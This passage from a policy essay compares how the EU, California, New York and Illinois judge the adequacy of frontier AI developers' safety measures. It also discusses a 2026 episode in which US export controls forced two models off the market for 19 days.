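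Such audits are still useful because they can reveal that a company doesn't follow its own procedures, and they make it keep records. Platforms must also publish the audit reports and their risk assessments, with confidential parts removed, so outsiders can see which definitions a company chose. But without agreed criteria, an audit of Larch's provider could confirm only that the provider had kept to its own limit.

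### Self-review in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves the judgement of adequacy to the developer. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it reviews its assessments and the "adequacy of mitigations" when it decides to release a model or use it extensively internally. The statute does not define adequacy or set a maximum risk.

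The state can require a developer to follow the framework it published and to avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer that follows a lax framework is therefore safer from penalties than one that sometimes breaks a strict framework, which gives developers a reason to promise less. Publication also gives them a reason to promise more, because customers, journalists and rivals can read a weak promise.

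SB 53 is clearer than the AI Act about models used inside a company. Large developers must send California's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. California would be less likely to have a dispute like the European one over research, although it would still have no stated level of risk to apply.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 forbade developers to deploy a model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A court could have decided after the fact whether a risk was unreasonable, much as British judges decided what was reasonably practicable in a coal mine. Developers could have objected that they would learn what was unreasonable only once they were in court. The governor negotiated changes that dropped the prohibition and brought the law closer to California's.

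The final version of New York's RAISE Act relies on published safety frameworks and incident reports. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), the law applies from 1 January 2027 to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The European audits suggest that the usefulness of these audits will depend on the criteria auditors use. If auditors measure each developer against its own framework, they will mostly learn whether it follows that framework. They would need common criteria to judge whether the framework itself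 is adequate, and Illinois has until 2028 to help develop them.

### Two models withdrawn for 19 days

A state can overrule a developer's judgement within days and without a published standard, as the US government showed in June 2026. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both were available again on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode.

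The fears about Fable 5's classifiers before the withdrawal were a reason to examine them closely, but did not establish a criterion for adequacy. Such a criterion would state which attackers the classifiers must stop and for how long. Export controls do not provide one because they govern who may receive a technology, not how safe it must be.

An executive order from the same month called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and stated that it did not require licensing. But OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Lawfare's analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*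 (November 2026). Without that information, outsiders can't tell what safeguard, if any, Anthropic had to improve before its models could return.

This approach has the advantage of speed. If the danger was serious, 19 days without two models was a small loss, and the EU's ordinary procedure would have taken far longer. The Commission could act almost as quickly under its emergency powers, but it would have to identify a likely breach of the Act and give reasons that the provider could challenge in court. An American developer that wants to know beforehand whether its safeguards are good enough has to ask the officials.
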